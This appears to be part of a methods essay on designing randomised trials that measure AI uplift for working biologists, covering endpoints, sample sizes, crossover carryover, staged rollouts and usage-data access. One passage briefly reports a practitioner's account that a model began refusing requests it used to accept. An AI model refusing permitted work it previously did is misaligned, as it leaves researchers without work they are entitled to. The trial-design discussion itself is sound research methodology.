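In a trial of tasks, the natural endpoint is the time to a usable result. This is measured from when the scientist receives the task until a colleague, who doesn't know whether the scientist used AI, accepts the result as good enough for the next step. Without this check, a scientist could appear faster just by handing in worse work.

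Romero-Severson and colleagues want objective measurements wherever possible. For example, an instrument's reading of how densely bacteria have grown is better than an observer's note that the yield was high. They also recommend choosing a procedure that hardly anyone in the control group can complete. That makes sense for a trial with novices, but working biologists complete most of what they start, so a trial with them should measure time and quality as well as success.

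In a trial of laboratories, researchers could count validated experiments, meaning those whose controls worked and that gave a clear positive or negative answer. They should count negative answers because learning that an idea is wrong is also progress. But this count would still understate the progress of a laboratory that uses AI to drop bad ideas before testing them.

Blinded quality ratings can partly correct for this. At the end of the trial, outside biologists could rate the importance of each laboratory's results without knowing which group the laboratory was in. Raters might recognise AI-assisted prose, so each laboratory should submit its data and figures in a standard form with very little text. Each result also needs several raters, because experts often disagree. If two raters' scores correlate at only 0.3, the average scores of two panels of five would correlate at about 0.68.

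### Checking time and failed attempts

Task times have to include the time scientists spend checking the AI's output, and researchers need to record that time separately to know what slows people down. Asking participants for an estimate at the end of the week would bring back the biases of surveys, so it is better to message them at random moments and ask what they are doing. Forty scientists who answer five messages a day for 20 working days give 4,000 answers. If 400 of those are "checking AI output", checking takes about 10% of their working time.

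Random messages also help when people do several things at once. METR found that its records of time per task were unreliable for some of the programmers in its second trial. The blogger Dubach mentions that work is hard to measure when several AI agents are running at the same time. A biologist may have the same problem if one agent analyses images and another searches the literature while she feeds her cells.

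Software can record some failures automatically. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026), every output from the program comes with a history of how it was made. With participants' consent, researchers could use these histories to count reruns and abandoned analyses. They would still need a notebook or an observer to record failures at the bench, where the costliest ones happen. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest having several observers take notes independently, so that one person's expectations don't shape the record.

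Researchers also have to count unfinished tasks. Suppose a scientist without AI finishes six tasks out of ten, in 10 days each, and gives up on four. With AI, she finishes the same six in 8 days each, plus two of the hard ones in 20 days each. Her average time per finished task rises from 10 days to 11 ((6 × 8 + 2 × 20) ÷ 8 = 11), even though she finished more tasks and was faster on the original six. Comparing the share of all tasks finished within a given number of days avoids this mistake.

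### How long to follow the scientists

A trial of tasks can finish within weeks, but a trial of laboratories probably needs at least a year, because people take time to learn the tools and extra analyses take time to lead to extra experiments. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, six months was long enough to see more projects but not more papers.

Biology papers take so long to appear that results based on them would describe AI models nobody used any more. Counting validated experiments for a year is a compromise between measuring early and measuring something meaningful. Researchers could keep counting both groups' papers afterwards, though the comparison would weaken once the control group also had the AI system.

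### How many scientists a trial needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in task time, with the usual 5% significance threshold. A few tasks take far longer than the rest, so comparing the logarithms of the times works better. A 20% cut lowers the natural logarithm by 0.223 (ln 0.8 = −0.223).

If half the participants work with AI and half without, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

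people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. δ is the effect, here 0.223, and σ is the standard deviation of log task times between people. If σ is 0.8, someone one standard deviation slower than average takes about 2.2 times as long, and each group needs about 202 people.

In a crossover trial, each scientist works both ways, with chance deciding which comes first. The total number needed is

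*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ_d² ÷ δ²

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two log times. If σ_d is 0.5, the trial needs about 40 people in total instead of 404. The saving is so large because a slow scientist is slow both times, so her slowness mostly cancels out.

The saving depends on how consistent people are. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between a scientist's two log times. If her tasks vary so much in difficulty that the correlation is only 0.5, σ_d rises to 0.8 and the trial needs about 101 people. Researchers would have to run a pilot with biologists to find out which correlation is more realistic.

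A two-group trial can get part of the same benefit by timing everyone on a task without AI before it starts, and then adjusting for each person's earlier speed. Randomising laboratories has the opposite effect on size, because people in the same laboratory tend to resemble one another. It multiplies the number of people by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of people per laboratory and *r* is the share of the variation that lies between laboratories. With eight people and an *r* of 0.2, the trial needs 2.4 times as many.

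| Design | People needed to detect a 20% cut | People needed to detect a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 40 | 177 |
| Two groups, adjusted for earlier speed | about 144 | about 640 |
| Two groups | 404 | about 1,810 |
| Two groups of eight-person laboratories | 976 (122 laboratories) | about 4,350 (544 laboratories) |

Most existing studies are much smaller. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, six of them on biology or biological risk, had a median of 110 participants. A simple two-group trial with 55 people in each group and the same spread of task times could reliably detect only a cut in task time of about 35% or more, so it could easily miss smaller gains that would still be useful to laboratories.

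### The price of a crossover

Drug researchers who run crossover trials wait between the two treatments until the first drug has left the body, but a biologist can't unlearn what she learned from an AI system. If she works with AI first and picks up a better way to design an experiment, she'll also use it in the second half, when she works without AI.

Suppose AI cuts task time by 20%, but people who have already used it are 10% faster without it than they would otherwise have been. Among those who start with AI, the cut then appears to be only 11% (0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89), and the trial's average over both orders is about 16%. If people who have got used to AI are instead 10% slower without it, the trial overestimates the cut, at about 24%.

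Randomising the order removes the effect of ordinary practice, which helps everyone in the second half, but it doesn't remove carryover from AI. Researchers could check for carryover by looking only at the first half, before anyone has switched. But with 40 people, this compares two groups of 20, which can reliably detect only a halving of task time and would miss carryover of the size in these examples.

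Using unrelated tasks in the two halves reduces the problem, because a trick for analysing images won't help much with planning a cloning experiment. But people's times are less consistent across very different tasks, so the trial needs more participants. A crossover also can't cover whole projects, because a researcher can't make the same discovery twice. It works for routine tasks that take hours or days, but measuring year-long effects requires separate groups.

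Carryover may also be one of AI's benefits. If a biologist learns a technique from a model and keeps using it for years, the lasting effect would be noise in a crossover trial but part of the measured gain in a two-group trial.

### What goes wrong in practice

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to METR, the Active Site trial with novices cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people over a year of dedicated work. The trial's cost falls between METR's estimates for two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, scarcer than funding.

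Working biologists' time would cost more, but a crossover design would limit the expense. If each task takes 40 hours and an hour costs $95, the rate in Anthropic's economic model, a crossover with 40 scientists doing two tasks each would cost about $300,000. A two-group trial with 404 scientists doing one task each would cost about $1.5 million. These estimates exclude staff, materials and laboratory space.

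Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper benchmarks that researchers run on each new model. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model with the same participants adds little to the total. METR also suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. In a slow-moving field like biology, a continuous trial may be the only way to see a trend.

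The AI system can also change during a trial while keeping the same name. For example, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Fable 5 in summer 2026, so a trial that ran from June to September would have tested two rather different versions. If everyone got the update on the same day, the comparison would still be fair, but it would measure the average effect of both versions. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing requests it used to accept. Of the nine challenges they list, they consider this the only one specific to language models, and they recommend that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

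A trial is weakened even more when the control group uses AI anyway. If 90% of the treated group and 40% of the control group use AI, the difference between the groups reflects only half of AI's effect, and the trial needs four times as many people. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, the share of people using AI for data analysis differed by seven percentage points between the groups. With a gap that small, detecting a 20% cut among users would take roughly 41,000 people per group.

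To deal with control participants who use AI against the rules, practitioners have tried or proposed lending them restricted laptops, blocking websites, and letting them admit violations afterwards without penalty. These measures can work for a few days in a rented laboratory, but they are unrealistic for a year in a working one, where biologists need the same internet to order supplies. It would be more sensible to let the control group use whatever AI it normally uses, record that use, and measure the gain from one additional system. A laboratory deciding whether to buy that system needs the same comparison.

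Measuring the effect of AI against no AI requires people who are willing to work without it, and METR had trouble finding them for its second trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some programmers held back tasks from the trial. To prevent this in studies of biologists, researchers should draw tasks from the laboratory's existing schedule instead of asking volunteers to list them. Giving up AI for half their tasks is also easier for volunteers to accept than giving it up for a year.

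Skill with AI varies too. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift, but could succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone first, or randomise experienced and inexperienced users separately so that the groups have the same mix of experience. They should also decide whether to measure the gain for today's typical biologist or for one who has learned to use the model well, since the first may be much smaller.

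### Rollouts and access programmes

Companies rarely give a new product to everyone at once, so researchers can compare the people who get access early with those still waiting. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considers this a cheap and underused opportunity.

Suppose a company has approved 120 laboratories and draws lots to decide which 40 get access in January, which in May and which in September. The 80 laboratories still waiting serve as a control group until May, and the last 40 do so until September. Laboratories have less reason to refuse because they all get access within the year. However, the comparison lasts only eight months, which is long enough to count experiments but probably too short to count papers.

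AI companies already run programmes that could work this way. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. In September 2026 the program had enrolled its first participants and was limited to US organisations. *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply, and approved biologists get safeguards designed for professional research. If approved applicants received access in random order, comparing laboratories admitted early with those admitted later would show how much the stricter public safeguards hold back legitimate research.

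OpenAI introduced its biology model in stages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), a research preview launched in April, and eligible organisations worldwide could get access from 11 September. A month later, OpenAI announced sponsored access for academic laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. That plan is open only to laboratories at US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

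Researchers could therefore compare American academic laboratories with similar ones in, say, Canada before and after October. But this would be a weak natural experiment because laboratories have to apply, research funding may change in only one country, and a Canadian biologist can use another company's model. A lottery among qualified American applicants would give a much clearer answer.

The largest programme is Anthropic's subscription offer for scientists, which starts with 10,000 seats. A principal investigator, the scientist who runs a laboratory, must apply. That person and up to 25 laboratory members get a free year, according to a notice from the University of Rhode Island. Ten thousand seats would cover 1,250 laboratories of eight people, more than twice the number needed to detect a 10% cut in task time. However, laboratories without the offer can buy the same subscription, which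 would shrink the difference between the groups.

Selection is a greater problem, because Anthropic gives its separate research credits to the highest-scoring applicants, after assessing each proposal for biosecurity concerns. Comparing winners with losers would mostly mean comparing stronger proposals with weaker ones. Comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it would be fairer, because a difference of a point or two is largely luck. However, few applicants are likely to be that close.

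Security screening limits what any of these programmes can show. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the things the company considers when deciding on access. A company can't reasonably assign access by lottery until it has screened applicants, so the results would apply to well-run institutions but perhaps not to small laboratories that would struggle to pass. Screening also takes time, and a laboratory may change its plans while it waits.

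Commercial interests are another limit. Anthropic can change or end the subscription offer at any time under its terms, though existing accounts keep their price for the promised period. A company also loses sales when it makes paying customers wait, and it may not want to publish a disappointing result. Before the first laboratory starts, researchers would need a contract that fixes the rollout dates and guarantees their right to publish.

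### Instrument and purchasing records

Many laboratory machines keep a log of every run, and shared facilities keep booking calendars. Purchasing departments have records of how many cells, chemicals and pieces of DNA each laboratory ordered. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they often go back years, so researchers could see how much work a laboratory was doing before it adopted AI.

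They may be most useful for explaining a disappointing result. If a laboratory's microscope was running for 95% of the available hours before a trial, the number of imaging experiments could rise by only about 5%, however good the AI system was. Researchers who knew this would check whether the experiments got better, or choose a laboratory with spare microscope time.

The records are a poor measure of output by themselves, because a failed run looks much like a successful one. Suppose a laboratory with AI orders 30% more DNA but produces only 10% more working constructs. It would look much more active in the records, but it would produce about 15% fewer working constructs from the same amount of DNA (1.1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.85). A laboratory that used AI to avoid pointless experiments could place fewer orders and make more findings. Researchers therefore need to match the records with notebooks or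 blinded ratings.

Privacy is easier to protect with these records than with conversations, but a booking calendar can still reveal how many hours one technician worked. Companies have more to lose, since their orders can reveal which proteins they are studying years before they announce a drug. Detailed DNA orders can also be sensitive for security reasons. An independent body could hold the records and release only totals, such as the number of runs per laboratory each month. These totals would be enough to measure activity but would hide which kinds of experiment had changed.

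### Outside access to usage data

AI companies' own records cover far more scientists than any trial could. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study its records: a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information, and METR. Each group designed its own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

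The outside researchers wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and anything that could help people break its rules. Otherwise, the groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections.

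The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. None of the three groups studied biologists specifically. A future group could measure how often biologists report back that a suggested experiment failed, or how many times they correct an analysis before accepting it.

Anthropic's staff revise such questions over several weeks to get them right, but outside groups couldn't do that because each new set of results needed a privacy review. The groups practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of mostly casual or creative conversations, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations. Biologists' technical conversations would probably differ even more from WildChat, so a biology study would need its own practice set, perhaps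 from scientists who agreed to share old conversations.

In the pilot, Anthropic altered or removed categories for security reasons if they described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. The share could be higher in biology, where legitimate and dangerous questions can look alike. Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why, so they could at least judge how much was missing.

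Commercial privacy could leave a larger gap in the data. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores business customers' data on cloud servers they control. This protects a drug company's secrets, but outside groups can't study the company's use of Claude through Anthropic. The available records would then come mostly from individuals and academics, who may use AI quite differently than companies do.

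Even complete usage records would not show what happened at the bench or what the scientist would have done without AI. Researchers could fill both gaps by asking participants in a randomised trial for permission to link their AI usage records to their laboratory results. Participants would lose the protection they have when researchers see only totals, and because conversations with AI often contain colleagues' unpublished data, the whole laboratory would have to consent.
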